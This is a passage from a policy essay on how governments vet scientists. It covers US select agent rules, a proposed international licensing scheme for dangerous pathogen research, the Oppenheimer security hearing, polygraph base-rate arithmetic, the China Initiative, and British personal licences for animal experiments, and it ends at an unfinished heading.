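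The board's point about prediction is strong, and the anthrax panel's refusal to believe in a bioterrorist profile supports it. Its argument that the FBI's extremely low refusal rate showed local institutions were already screening people very effectively is weaker. The FBI looks for convictions, illegal drug use and the other facts on its list, so a low rate shows only that institutions seldom put forward people with such a record. It is not evidence of how well they would recognise someone like Ivins, who had no such record for nearly all of his career.

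The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) drew attention to the time after hiring, noting that the people accused or convicted in several major American terrorism and espionage cases had already passed screening. Ivins had worked at Fort Detrick for 21 years when the letters were mailed. An FBI approval lasted five years in 2009 and now lasts three, but a scientist's life can change a great deal in three years, and colleagues are more likely than a database check to detect the change. That is a good reason for the reporting procedures now required at Tier 1 laboratories, provided people trust them enough to admit to problems such as depression.

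### What the rules cost research

The National Research Council's committee devoted a chapter to personnel because researchers were very worried that checks would make it hard to attract and keep good staff, according to the National Academies. Beatrice Dias and colleagues tested some of these fears in a 2010 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They counted papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, as well as the papers' authors, new authors and collaborations between institutions. For comparison, they used papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent.

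The worst fears did not come true. After 2002 the number of papers and authors grew, new authors entered the field faster, and more institutions worked together. Research did not become concentrated in a few institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to. American scientists wrote more papers on Ebola with foreign colleagues, but fewer on anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria.

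They did find two harmful effects. Turnover among authors rose in select agent research but not in *Klebsiella* research. The larger effect was that each paper cost roughly two to five times as much American research funding as before.

The rules may not explain the whole increase, because funding was changing at the same time. The University of Maryland researchers whose proposal is described below reported that NIH funding for bioterrorism research rose from $53 million in 2001 to a requested $1.9 billion for 2007. When a budget grows about 36-fold in six years, much of the money is likely to go to new buildings and inexperienced teams, and papers per dollar would probably fall even without new rules. The new money could also explain why new authors kept arriving despite the checks. The study is good evidence that select agent research became less efficient, but it can't show how much of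 that was due to vetting people rather than to the funding increase or the other new requirements, such as inspections, locks and inventories.

### The Maryland proposal

The select agent rules are meant to establish whether a person can be trusted with a particular germ. John Steinbruner, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, thought they did not address the greater threat, research that turns an ordinary germ into a highly dangerous one. He outlined an early version of his alternative in a discussion paper, *Protective Oversight of Biotechnology* (2002). Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues presented the full design in *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007), which is probably the most detailed plan for collective vetting written for any science.

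Elisa Harris, one of Steinbruner's co-authors, wrote in *Dual Use Biotechnology Research* that an Australian mousepox experiment was perhaps the first to alert some scientists and officials to the risks. Researchers who were trying to control mice by making them infertile put a mouse gene into the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were normally resistant to mousepox, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox.

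Steinbruner and colleagues worried more about well-meaning scientists like these than about terrorists. A terrorist group has to hide, so it can hardly do the basic science itself and would have to take the knowledge from legitimate laboratories. They also thought the government's list of select agents was a poor guide to danger, partly because it could not include pathogens that nobody had made yet. The list had always included anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, but until October 2005 it left out the 1918 influenza strain, which killed between 20 and 40 million people in a year.

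They argued that "no individual or research team, however competent, honorable, and patriotic" should decide alone on research that could endanger a large part of humanity. Bostrom and colleagues published a similar argument, the unilateralist's curse, nine years later.

Their system would have required two approvals, one for the people and the laboratory and another for each project.

Every scientist, student and technician who wanted to do the research would need a personal licence from a national authority. To get one, they would have to:

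- be technically qualified, through a degree or experience
- complete training on how others could misuse their work and on the rules that govern it
- have nothing in their background that made them unsuitable, such as a past breach of biosafety rules.

The authority would work with other government agencies on the background checks. A licence would last up to five years, as long as its holder reported on her work annually and broke no related rules. Laboratories would also need a licence, which would last up to ten years. People who worked in a licensed building without doing the research, such as secretaries and cleaners, would not need a licence, but the authority would check their backgrounds before they could enter areas where pathogens were stored.

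Each project would then go to one of three bodies, depending on how dangerous it was.

| Level | Examples of research it would review | Reviewers | Time to decide | US researchers affected, 2000 to mid-2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Making an unlisted pathogen more virulent | At least five voting members, one of whom represents the public | 45 days | 2,119 |
| National | Making a listed pathogen more virulent, or turning it into a powder | Up to 20 experts and others | 60 days | 133 |
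| International | Any work with smallpox or the 1918 influenza virus; making a listed pathogen resistant to vaccines | Up to 15 scientists and security experts | 45 days | 185 |

The last column comes from a survey of journal articles. Steinbruner and colleagues counted 2,574 researchers at 310 American institutions whose published work would have needed review, 137 of them at more than one level. The work needing review made up less than 1% of American publications on bacteria, viruses and prions. The number of licences would have been higher, because the survey misses secret research, unpublished commercial work, and technicians not named on papers.

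The Maryland group proposed to assign each project to a level by judging how easily the pathogen spreads and how badly it harms its host. Smallpox, for example, ranks higher than most germs on both. If an experiment might move a pathogen into a more dangerous level, the rules for that level would apply before the experiment began. The group admitted that scientists had no agreed measurements of either property, even for famous pathogens, so it also drew up a list of experiments for each level.

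In the mousepox experiment, researchers inserted a mouse gene into a virus that infects mice and belongs to the same family as smallpox. The list assigns that combination to the national level, so a committee would have examined the plan in advance if the list had been in force.

### The questions for each project

All three bodies would use the same criteria, which Steinbruner and colleagues developed after a trial in which reviewers judged five hypothetical projects. There were six headings, each with one or more yes-or-no questions:

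1. Biosafety: does the plan protect the public and the environment?
2. Research plan: does it fit the stated reason for the work, and is there a scientific reason why safer methods would not do?
3. Public health: does the pathogen exist in nature, or is nature likely to produce it, and will the work explain how existing diseases develop?
4. Biodefence: does the work answer a threat for which there is credible evidence, and will it lead to a defence that greatly reduces that threat?
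5. Necessity: is there no defence against the pathogen at present, and would it be impossible to develop one without making the pathogen?
6. Impact: will the results be new and clear enough to guide policy, and would it be hard for others to use them to cause harm?

Too many negative answers would give the project a low rating under that heading. The committee would consider the ratings but would not be bound by them. It could approve the project, require changes or refer it to a higher level. In rare cases it could approve a project but restrict who could see the results. It would record its reasons in the minutes.

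The mousepox experiment would have done badly under the public health heading, since the altered virus did not exist in nature and was not expected to arise there. But the researchers were working on pest control, which none of the six headings really fits, and they had not set out to make the virus deadlier. The committee would have had to foresee what the experts doing the work had not, or reject the project only because nobody knew what would happen. Steinbruner and colleagues partly allowed for unexpected results. If an experiment unexpectedly produced something more dangerous, the scientist would have to work out with a higher body how to handle it.

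### How the plan judged people

The personal licence is the less developed half of the plan. Its tests of competence are sensible and modest, but the background check is vague. The authors gave only one example of a disqualifying fact, a past biosafety violation, and national authorities would have had to decide the rest. They criticised the American law of 2002 for making nationality a major criterion, and they wanted to ensure that nobody lost a licence for political reasons. But a national government that grants licences after a background check could easily withhold them for such reasons. The authors put more effort into protecting scientists whose projects were rejected, and expected them to have a right of appeal to national courts.

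Ivins would probably have got a licence easily, because he was well qualified and the application form asked mainly for academic credentials and past jobs. The strictest security measures, such as constant video monitoring and rules against working alone, were for projects at the international level, which ordinary work with anthrax would not have reached. The plan accepted a greater risk of a crime that might kill five people to concentrate on preventing events that might kill millions. That choice is defensible, but the plan would have been a poor defence against the attack that had made American politicians care about the subject.

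The plan's main strength is that it combines personal vetting with project review, so each can catch some of what the other misses. A dangerous person with a clean record and a harmless-looking project could still pass both. Steinbruner and colleagues relied on routine reporting to make such a person easier to catch. Officials would compare laboratories' reports with one another and with journal articles and patents.

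### Why no country adopted it

Brickley's *Science police needed?* reports that Steinbruner was used to a strong negative reaction when he presented the idea to scientists. Researchers value the freedom to pursue any idea, and he was proposing to give outsiders, some of them not scientists, the legal power to stop them. The Maryland group replied that the plan would affect less than 1% of the relevant publications. The group also observed that most scientists are confident of their own good intentions but "distinctly less confident of their colleagues collectively", and hoped this would lead the profession to accept review as a safeguard for everyone.

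Another objection was that people who mean harm would not apply for a licence. The reply is that if everybody else reports their work, unreported work is more suspicious and easier to prosecute. This is reasonable for individuals but much weaker for governments. The paper conceded that a state could exempt its own laboratories. It expressed hope that the United Nations Security Council would then order inspections, which seems optimistic, since each of the five permanent members can veto an inspection of itself.

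Secrecy was probably the greatest obstacle. Information about an extreme risk would have to go to the international body even if a company regarded it as a trade secret or a government had classified it. The authors acknowledged that there was no widely agreed basis for requiring this. In 2001 the United States had blocked an agreement on checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. By 2007 it was building a large new biodefence centre at Fort Detrick, partly to study what future attackers might do. Because the United States had refused inspections of its laboratories, it was unlikely to let foreign scientists approve the experiments done there.

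The overseers might also abuse their power. They would hold detailed plans for the world's most dangerous experiments and valuable commercial secrets. Steinbruner and colleagues thought that restraining the overseers would be harder in the long run than making scientists comply. They proposed limits on the use of the information, with lawsuits and possibly criminal penalties for leaks. Scientists could also challenge a rejection in their national courts, but a court in one country might allow an experiment that the international body had forbidden to everyone.

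The plan needed a treaty that almost every country would join and an agency that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The authors expected many people to call it impossible, and suggested smaller steps in the meantime, such as making the NIH guidelines compulsory for all laboratories. In August 2008 Harris presented the plan to a meeting of experts on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. In her slides, *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2008), she described a range of options for oversight and promised scientists that they would not face excessive regulation. No government proposed the treaty, and nine months after the meeting the American advisory board rejected even a national reliability programme.

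American law does contain a small part of the idea. Researchers need the government's permission before they do three kinds of experiment with select agents, one of which is making a pathogen resistant to drugs that doctors use against it. In 2024 the government received two requests, both to produce versions of botulinum toxin, and approved them.

### Changes in 2025

The list of select agents changed on 16 January 2025. Such changes affect who needs vetting. Scientists need the FBI's approval if their pathogen is added to the list, and no longer need it if the only listed pathogen they work with is removed.

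On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, which restricted federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. It ended funding for such work in countries like China and Iran, and paused it elsewhere until officials had written a stricter policy. The order set no new test for individual scientists, but it increased the penalties their employers could face. If a researcher breaks the rules, the government may attribute the violation to her institution and bar it from federal life science grants for up to five years. To avoid that risk, a university may well begin to vet its biologists more strictly than the law requires, by whatever standards it chooses.

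## Loyalty checks on scientists, from the atomic bomb to the China Initiative

The FBI's check on people who handle dangerous pathogens looks for recorded facts such as a conviction. American nuclear scientists have faced a more searching test since the 1940s. Officials deciding on a clearance try to predict whether someone will keep secrets, so they look at that person's friends, family, politics and past lies. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, to judge the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the people who worked for it.

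### How a clearance works

Investigators collect information about a person, and officials compare it with written criteria. A person who loses a clearance can contest the decision. The best-documented example is the case of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs. The Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, explained the first steps in his letter of charges, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (1953), and the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) described the rest in its decision:

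1. The general manager suspended the clearance and sent the employee a list of allegations.
2. The employee had 30 days to reply in writing and ask for a hearing. Without a reply, the general manager decided from the file.
3. A security board of three people heard witnesses and recommended whether to restore the clearance. The employee could challenge a member of the board for cause.
4. The employee could ask a separate review board to reconsider.
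5. The general manager made his own recommendation, and the commissioners decided.

The Commission's criteria called for an "overall, commonsense judgment" of whether a clearance would endanger the country. In April 1953 President Eisenhower signed an executive order that required agencies to suspend anyone whose employment might not be "clearly consistent" with national security. Under this test, unlike in a criminal trial, doubt counted against the employee, so a board could refuse a clearance to someone it thought 90% likely to be safe. Nichols wrote that "until disproved", his allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's honesty, conduct and loyalty.

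### The charges and the votes

Many of the allegations concerned Communists Oppenheimer had known before and during the war, including his wife, his brother and a former fiancée. He had also given money to causes that the Communist Party supported.

The most serious allegation against Oppenheimer involved his friend Haakon Chevalier. In late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier asked whether Oppenheimer would pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but did not tell security officers until August 1943. When he did, he invented a more complicated story to protect Chevalier, and withheld Chevalier's name until a general ordered him to give it in December.

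The last allegation was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. In 1949 he chaired the Commission's scientific advisory committee, which recommended against a crash programme to build the weapon. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

The security board, chaired by Gordon Gray, heard 40 witnesses in April and May 1954. It found no evidence of disloyalty and credited Oppenheimer with an unusual ability to keep secrets. But it voted two to one against restoring his clearance, because the evidence left what the majority called "reasonable doubts" (Time, *THE ATOM*). On 29 June, the day before his consulting contract would have expired, the Commission also voted against restoring his clearance, four to one.

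### Loyal, but a security risk

The result looked contradictory to many people. Physics Today printed a protest from the council of the American Physical Society, which was "deeply perturbed" that the board had attested to Oppenheimer's loyalty and discretion while advising against his clearance. Zuckert (1954), one of the four commissioners in the majority, wrote in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission* that the public wrongly took "security risk" to mean active disloyalty. He argued that "every human being is to some degree a security risk" because anyone who feels pain or loves a family can be pressured. He said officials had to estimate the size of the risk and decide whether the person's work justified it.

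On this view, a loyal person can be a security risk if, for example, she drinks heavily or lies to investigators. That is reasonable, but it leaves officials to decide which faults matter. The physicist Henry Smyth, the only dissenting commissioner, argued that character and associations mattered only if they made it more likely that secrets would get out (Smyth, 1954). Officials had examined the previous 15 years of Oppenheimer's life and kept him under surveillance for much of the last 11, and nothing in the record suggested that he had ever disclosed a secret.

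The majority treated character as a reason in itself to deny clearance. It listed six occasions when it believed Oppenheimer had lied or contradicted himself, and concluded that he had put himself outside the rules that governed others. Its best evidence was the Chevalier affair, in which Oppenheimer, by his own admission, had lied to an officer investigating espionage. Smyth also called this inexcusable, but pointed out that it had happened 11 years earlier and that Oppenheimer had done nothing similar since. He thought the other five examples were mostly lapses of memory or misreadings of the record.

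Zuckert wrote that no single incident would have persuaded him, and that he relied on the combination. The weakness of this method is that the number of incidents depends partly on how long officials have been looking. Suppose each year of surveillance has a 10% chance of turning up something that looks suspicious about a loyal person. After 11 years, there is a 69% chance that her file contains at least one such incident. Officials who count incidents without allowing for this will tend to distrust the people they have watched longest.

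The Gray board said that nobody should be tried for his opinions, but it also found that the hydrogen bomb project would have moved faster if Oppenheimer had supported it enthusiastically. His lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how scientists could safely advise the government if a later board might measure their enthusiasm. The commissioners in the majority said they had given his opinions no weight. Even if that is true, the letter that suspended him included the allegation about the hydrogen bomb. A panel that vetted AI researchers could make the same mistake with someone who argued that a system was too dangerous to build.

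### The hearing behind the hearing

On paper, Oppenheimer had most of the protections a fair procedure needs. He had four lawyers, could question every witness and had several chances to put his case. The majority concluded that his hearing had been just.

But the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had worked secretly to secure the result, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case. Strauss had distrusted Oppenheimer for years. He chose the members of the Gray board, largely because he expected them to vote his way, and arranged for them to spend a week studying the files with the Commission's lawyer before the hearing. The FBI illegally tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers, and sent Strauss and the Commission's lawyer at least 273 reports based on the taps.

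The Commission's lawyer got a top-secret clearance in eight days. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Garrison, at first decided not to apply for one, and when he changed his mind in March, Strauss made sure it did not come through in time. The Commission withheld documents that Garrison requested because they were secret, then declassified some during the hearing to surprise witnesses. Some of the contradictions that the majority treated as lies arose when Oppenheimer had to answer questions about papers he had not been able to review. After the hearing, the Commission would not let his lawyers argue before it in person. They learned what Nichols had recommended only when the Commission published it.

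On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision. Granholm (2022), in *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision*, called the process flawed and said it had violated the Commission's own regulations. Her order found that these failures had made the hearing unfair, but it did not decide whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance.

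Eight people on two panels voted on the case, but their judgements were not independent, so they were a weaker safeguard against one person's error than eight separate judgements would have been. One man picked the first panel and influenced what it read, then voted as a member of the second, which relied on the first panel's record. Rules for vetting scientists therefore need to say who chooses the judges, who controls the file and how an appeal works.

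### Qian Xuesen

Oppenheimer could no longer work for the government after he lost his clearance, but he stayed in the United States. Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources) went to work for a rival government.

Qian came from China in 1935 on a scholarship to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He became a leading expert on rockets at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 he travelled to Germany to question its rocket engineers for the United States. In 1949 he decided to apply for American citizenship, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Kansas City.

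In 1950 the FBI accused Qian Xuesen of having been a communist, and he lost his clearance. He was furious and decided to return to China, but the US government barred him from leaving for five years. According to Caltech, it lifted the ban on 4 August 1955 in exchange for American pilots captured during the Korean War. In China he led the development of the Dongfeng missiles, according to the Nuclear Museum. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had tried to keep him, called his removal "the stupidest thing this country ever did", a remark that the Los Angeles Times' *One year ago* (2010) traces to the magazine Aviation Week.

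Some officials continued to believe that Qian had been a spy. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency accused him of taking technology from the Titan missile programme. *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret* (Aftergood, 2008) showed that this was impossible, because the government awarded the first Titan contract in October 1955, after Qian had left. A congressional report also claimed in 1999 that he had been a spy, but his supporters said the claim lacked evidence, according to Macmillan's history textbook *The American Promise*.

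The government's treatment of him makes little sense whether or not he was a spy, because it either drove away one of the country's best rocket scientists or released an expert to the country it suspected him of serving. Some of the secrets he knew may have gone out of date during his five years without access, but he could still design rockets and run a large programme.

In *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (2026), Cole Donovan, who was responsible for research security at the White House science office, uses Qian's case as a warning about today's rules. He points out that when an agency refuses a grant because of an applicant's foreign ties, the applicant still has the idea. The refusal may convince her that it is valuable, and she can look for money abroad. Checks on people can therefore protect the government's money while making it more likely that a rival gets the research.

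The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence of how often it operates. Donovan's other named example is Erdal Arıkan, whose mathematics helped the Chinese company Huawei to lead in 5G wireless technology. Donovan acknowledges that Arıkan left the United States because he could not get long-term funding, not because anyone doubted his loyalty. Donovan says officials have briefed him on further cases, but outsiders cannot examine them. China might also have built long-range missiles without Qian, though probably later. Qian's case shows how much harm a wrongful exclusion can do, but he was an exceptional scientist, so it doesn't show the average harm.

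### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Any method of finding disloyal scientists has to account for how rare they are. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked out the consequences for the polygraph, or lie detector, which records heart rate and other bodily changes while a person answers questions. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, paid for the study.

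The study's example has 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The council thought no real polygraph could do this well in screening. Examiners must choose a threshold, the score above which someone fails.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal employees flagged per spy caught | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
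|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | About 200 | 0.5% |
| High, to spare loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | About 20 | 4.9% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If p is the share of spies among the employees, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal employees who fail, then

P(spy | fails) = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)].

With the low threshold, the test flags 80% of spies and 16% of loyal people. Because there are 999 loyal people for every spy, only about 0.5% of the people it flags are spies.

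Raising the threshold clears most of the loyal employees but lets eight of the ten spies pass. If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution, a threshold in between would catch five spies and flag roughly 350 loyal employees, or 70 for each spy caught. No threshold avoids this trade-off. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a test that passed everyone would correctly classify 99.9% of the employees and catch no spies.

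The same test is more useful after a crime. If investigators have narrowed a theft to ten suspects, one of whom is guilty, a suspect who fails at the low threshold has about a 36% chance of being guilty. The council found that polygraphs distinguish lies from truth much better than chance in tests about specific incidents, at least among people with no training in beating them. Screening is harder, because examiners must ask vague questions about a whole career, and a trained spy may be able to control the responses the machine measures. The council also found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react as liars do. A lie detector might therefore flag loyal people from a suspected minority more often than other loyal people.

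Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen healthy people, but they usually have a more accurate second test for those who test positive. The council found no such test for spies. A second test that was only as accurate as the first, and made independent errors, would leave about six spies and 256 loyal employees under suspicion, or 40 loyal employees for each spy. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because someone who is nervous in one test is likely to be nervous in the next.

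The council concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees, and that a failed test should lead at most to further investigation. It accepted that the test might deter spies or prompt confessions, because people believe it works. By 2007 the Energy Department had cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people means that fewer loyal employees fail, but it improves the ratio of false alarms to spies only if spies are more common in the most sensitive jobs. That is likely, since those jobs have the secrets that spies want.

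### The China Initiative

In 2018, under the first Trump administration, the Department of Justice began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute espionage and theft for the Chinese government. Many scientists came under investigation because of their ties to China. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that prosecutors charged about two dozen academics, most of them of Chinese origin. Some of the prosecutions failed, including that of Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. The department ended the programme on 23 February 2022.

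The defence news site C4ISRNET counts 77 cases in all. In about 30% of them, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese partners or funding, although the rules often did not require disclosure, and in some cases the partners or funding did not exist. Prosecutors dropped most of the charges against scientists. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, is the only professor C4ISRNET lists as convicted by a jury. His convictions, none of which was for stealing research, were for lying to Pentagon investigators about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme for scientists, filing false tax returns and failing to report a foreign bank account.

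Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities blames the failures on investigators' use of proxies, facts that are easy to find but only loosely connected with spying. Investigators treated a co-authored paper as proof that two scientists had worked closely together, or an old affiliation as a current one. The polygraph has a similar fault, since it measures anxiety rather than lying. But nobody has published error rates for the proxies, so nobody can draw up a table for the China Initiative like the National Research Council's for the polygraph.

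Most of the China Initiative's academic cases collapsed, which shows that prosecutors charged people they could not prove had done anything wrong. These cases alone are not enough to judge the whole programme, because about 70% of its cases were not about academics' disclosures, and some of those may have been well founded.

### How scientists responded

To measure the effect on other scientists, Xie, Lin and colleagues (*Caught in the crossfire*, 2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities and used the addresses on published papers to track scientists who left the country. The survey ran online from December 2021 to March 2022, so it included the last weeks of the China Initiative.

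| Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Find it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Feel unsafe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have considered leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoid applying for federal grants | 45% |
| Fear conducting research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | More than a third |

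These figures come from several summaries of the study, including one by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, and one by China Daily (2023), a Chinese state newspaper.

Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer the survey, which would make the percentages too high, though some may have been too frightened to reply. Two of the authors also chair the data and research committee of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns for these scientists, and that is a reason for care, although the paper went through peer review. The survey had no comparison group. The pandemic had disrupted travel and student visas for nearly two years, so scientists of other backgrounds might also have said recruitment had become harder.

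Departures can be measured without asking scientists how they feel. According to SCCEI, the number of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The data are affiliations from more than 2.3 million papers, according to the study's preprint. But departures were already increasing before 2018, and Chinese universities were competing harder for scientists, so comparing the years before and after can't separate those causes from fear of prosecution. Most of the scientists born in China still intended to stay.

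*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined a related campaign, in which the NIH investigated the foreign ties of researchers it funded. After the investigations began, scientists who had previously worked with colleagues in China published less in the life sciences, and their work had less influence. Some of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study explained why. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Twelve interviews can't establish how common these experiences were, but they suggest that investigations affect many people who are not accused of anything.

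The evidence from AI is more mixed. C4ISRNET cites figures from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on about 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87% of them were still in the United States. But fewer new researchers were arriving. The share of NeurIPS authors educated in China who were working in China rose from about 30% in 2019 to 68% by 2025. China's own AI industry grew a great deal in those years, which probably explains part of the change.

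### Two staff and 27,000 awards

The Pentagon also pays for university research, and scientists may publish most of it. Before it makes an award, it is supposed to check researchers' disclosures of foreign funding and jobs. Having written a paper with a scientist in China is not enough reason by itself to refuse an award.

The Pentagon had only two people to oversee more than 27,000 research awards, C4ISRNET reported in 2026, citing a declassified May 2025 report by the Pentagon's inspector general. The inspector general also found that about 80% of a sample of Air Force awards lacked documents that could show a conflict of interest. The Air Force and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, had also failed to carry out required annual checks for researchers who had joined banned foreign recruitment programmes.

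In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its AI office to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" of academics, and to build a shared database of grants. The Pentagon has refused to say what the tools will look for or how they will weigh what they find, and says it never discloses such criteria. Oppenheimer received a written list of the allegations against him, whereas this secrecy makes it harder for scientists to correct errors.

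A congressional committee has already used AI to look for suspicious research, and the results contained errors. In its report, the committee named a Chinese state laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or funding. The committee also listed a paper as Pentagon-funded when it had only cited Pentagon-funded work. Smith observed that human investigators had made the same kinds of mistake during the China Initiative. AI tools trained on publication records could repeat them faster and on a larger scale.

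Better tools would help the two overseers, but most warnings would still be false if real threats are rare. If 27 of the 27,000 awards involved a dangerous hidden tie, an AI tool that caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 22 correct warnings and 1,350 false ones. If each warning took a day to investigate, two people would need about three years. They would be tempted to trust the tool, which most of the specialists C4ISRNET interviewed warned against.

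### The case for checks

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed its design to the Soviet Union after British security officers had cleared him for secret work. A British court convicted him in 1950. His case supports both the argument that the danger justifies strict checks and the objection that the checks miss the people who matter most. The polygraph example shows why they miss them, since a threshold high enough to spare almost every loyal employee also lets most of the spies through.

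David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for Pentagon clearances, argues that officials need automated tools to find the cases that deserve attention, because there are so many researchers and institutions to check. He says people should then judge context and intent. He thinks a computer and a human together are more likely to catch applicants who deliberately deceive. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst, accepts AI for simple tasks such as comparing disclosure forms with lists of banned organisations. For the rest, he wants more staff who can read Chinese and understand the rules.

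The simple tasks in vetting are the easiest to defend. Every applicant answers the same questions on a disclosure form, whatever her ancestry, and can pass by answering honestly. Lieber's conviction shows that such questions can expose real concealment. The questions are fair only if the rules state clearly what scientists must disclose, and during the China Initiative the rules often did not. The inspector general's findings suggest that the Pentagon could improve its checks considerably by collecting the documents it already requires before trying to predict anyone's loyalty.

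Donovan would put more effort into protecting dangerous information and less into screening grant applicants. The government would classify research that could harm national security, require clearances for it and leave the rest open. A scientist without a clearance could still work on everything else, so wrongly denying her one would do less harm. But many science agencies lack the authority to classify new research, and small companies may not be able to afford clearances for all their staff. Private companies also develop most advanced technology, so the government would have to decide how far to protect research it did not fund, including at AI companies that employ many foreign researchers.

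## Personal licences for animal experiments in Britain

In Britain, a scientist who wants to inject a mouse with an experimental drug needs a licence in her own name. The officials who issue it are mostly concerned with whether she can handle the mouse and give the injection properly, unlike those who decide on American security clearances.

The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires three permissions before anyone carries out a "regulated procedure". The person needs a personal licence for that kind of procedure on that kind of animal. The procedure must be part of a programme of work covered by a project licence. The project licence must also name the place where the procedure is carried out, and that place must normally belong to a licensed establishment. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, issues all three licences in England, Scotland and Wales.

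A procedure falls under the Act if it has a scientific or educational purpose and may hurt the animal at least as much as a needle inserted by a good vet. Withholding food can count, and so can breeding animals with a harmful genetic defect. Using an anaesthetic makes no difference, because the test is how much the procedure might hurt without one. The Act protects all living vertebrates except humans, as well as cephalopods such as octopuses. It does not cover farming or ordinary veterinary treatment.

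### How a new researcher gets a licence

The Home Office's *Guidance on the operation of the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* (2024) and the Home Office's *Guidance for training and continuous professional development* (2024) describe the process. A doctoral student starting work with mice would go through these steps:

1. She must be at least 18. The Home Office expects five GCSEs, the examinations that English pupils take at about 16, including one in a biological science, or an equivalent qualification.
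2. She passes courses on the law, ethics, the biology and care of mice, signs of pain, simple procedures and humane killing. Bodies independent of the course providers accredit the courses.
3. The training officer at her workplace endorses her application.
4. The Home Office checks her age, education, certificates and endorsement, and aims to decide within 20 working days. It asks an inspector for advice only in some cases.
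5. Once she has the licence, she works under supervision until the project's leader and the training officer are satisfied that she is competent in each technique.

The licence covers only the categories of procedure she has applied for.

| Category | What it allows | Training beyond the basic courses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Minor procedures without sedation, painkillers or general anaesthesia | None |
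| B | Minor procedures with sedation, painkillers or brief anaesthesia; brief surgery from which the animal does not wake | Anaesthesia for minor procedures |
| C | Surgery under general anaesthesia; prolonged anaesthesia | Advanced anaesthesia and principles of surgery |
| D | Drugs that paralyse the muscles | Categories A to C, plus further training and experience |
| E | Procedures on a particular training course | Set by the course provider |
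| F | Anything else | Agreed with the Home Office |

The endorsement is the only step at which anyone considers the applicant's character. The *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986* originally required a sponsor who held a personal licence and knew the applicant's qualifications, training, experience and character. Since 2013 the sponsor has been the establishment's training officer, who must still know the applicant's character. But the Act sets no standard of good character, and the Home Office's list of what it checks does not mention character. An explicit test of competence was added to the Act in 1998.

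The training officer works for the organisation that wants the applicant to start, so she is not an independent judge. If she refuses to endorse the applicant, he can look for a post at another establishment. The system is still collective vetting, because no employer can let a person do the work without a licence from the state, and if the Home Office revokes that licence, the holder cannot do the work at any establishment.

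The licence has no end date, but the Home Office reviews it at least every five years. The training officer also has to review the holder's skills at least that often. Someone who has not used a category, or worked with a species, for five years should retrain before going back to it. A licence holder can usually work at any licensed establishment, though a new establishment should expect to assess the holder again.

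The Home Office can suspend a licence to protect an animal, and the holder must then stop all procedures at once. It can revoke the licence of someone who breaks a condition and can no longer be trusted with the responsibility. The holder can contest a planned revocation, unless her employer requested it because she no longer works mainly there. Officials therefore give character more weight after granting a licence than before, and they judge it by how the holder has worked with animals.

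### Who decides whether the experiment should happen

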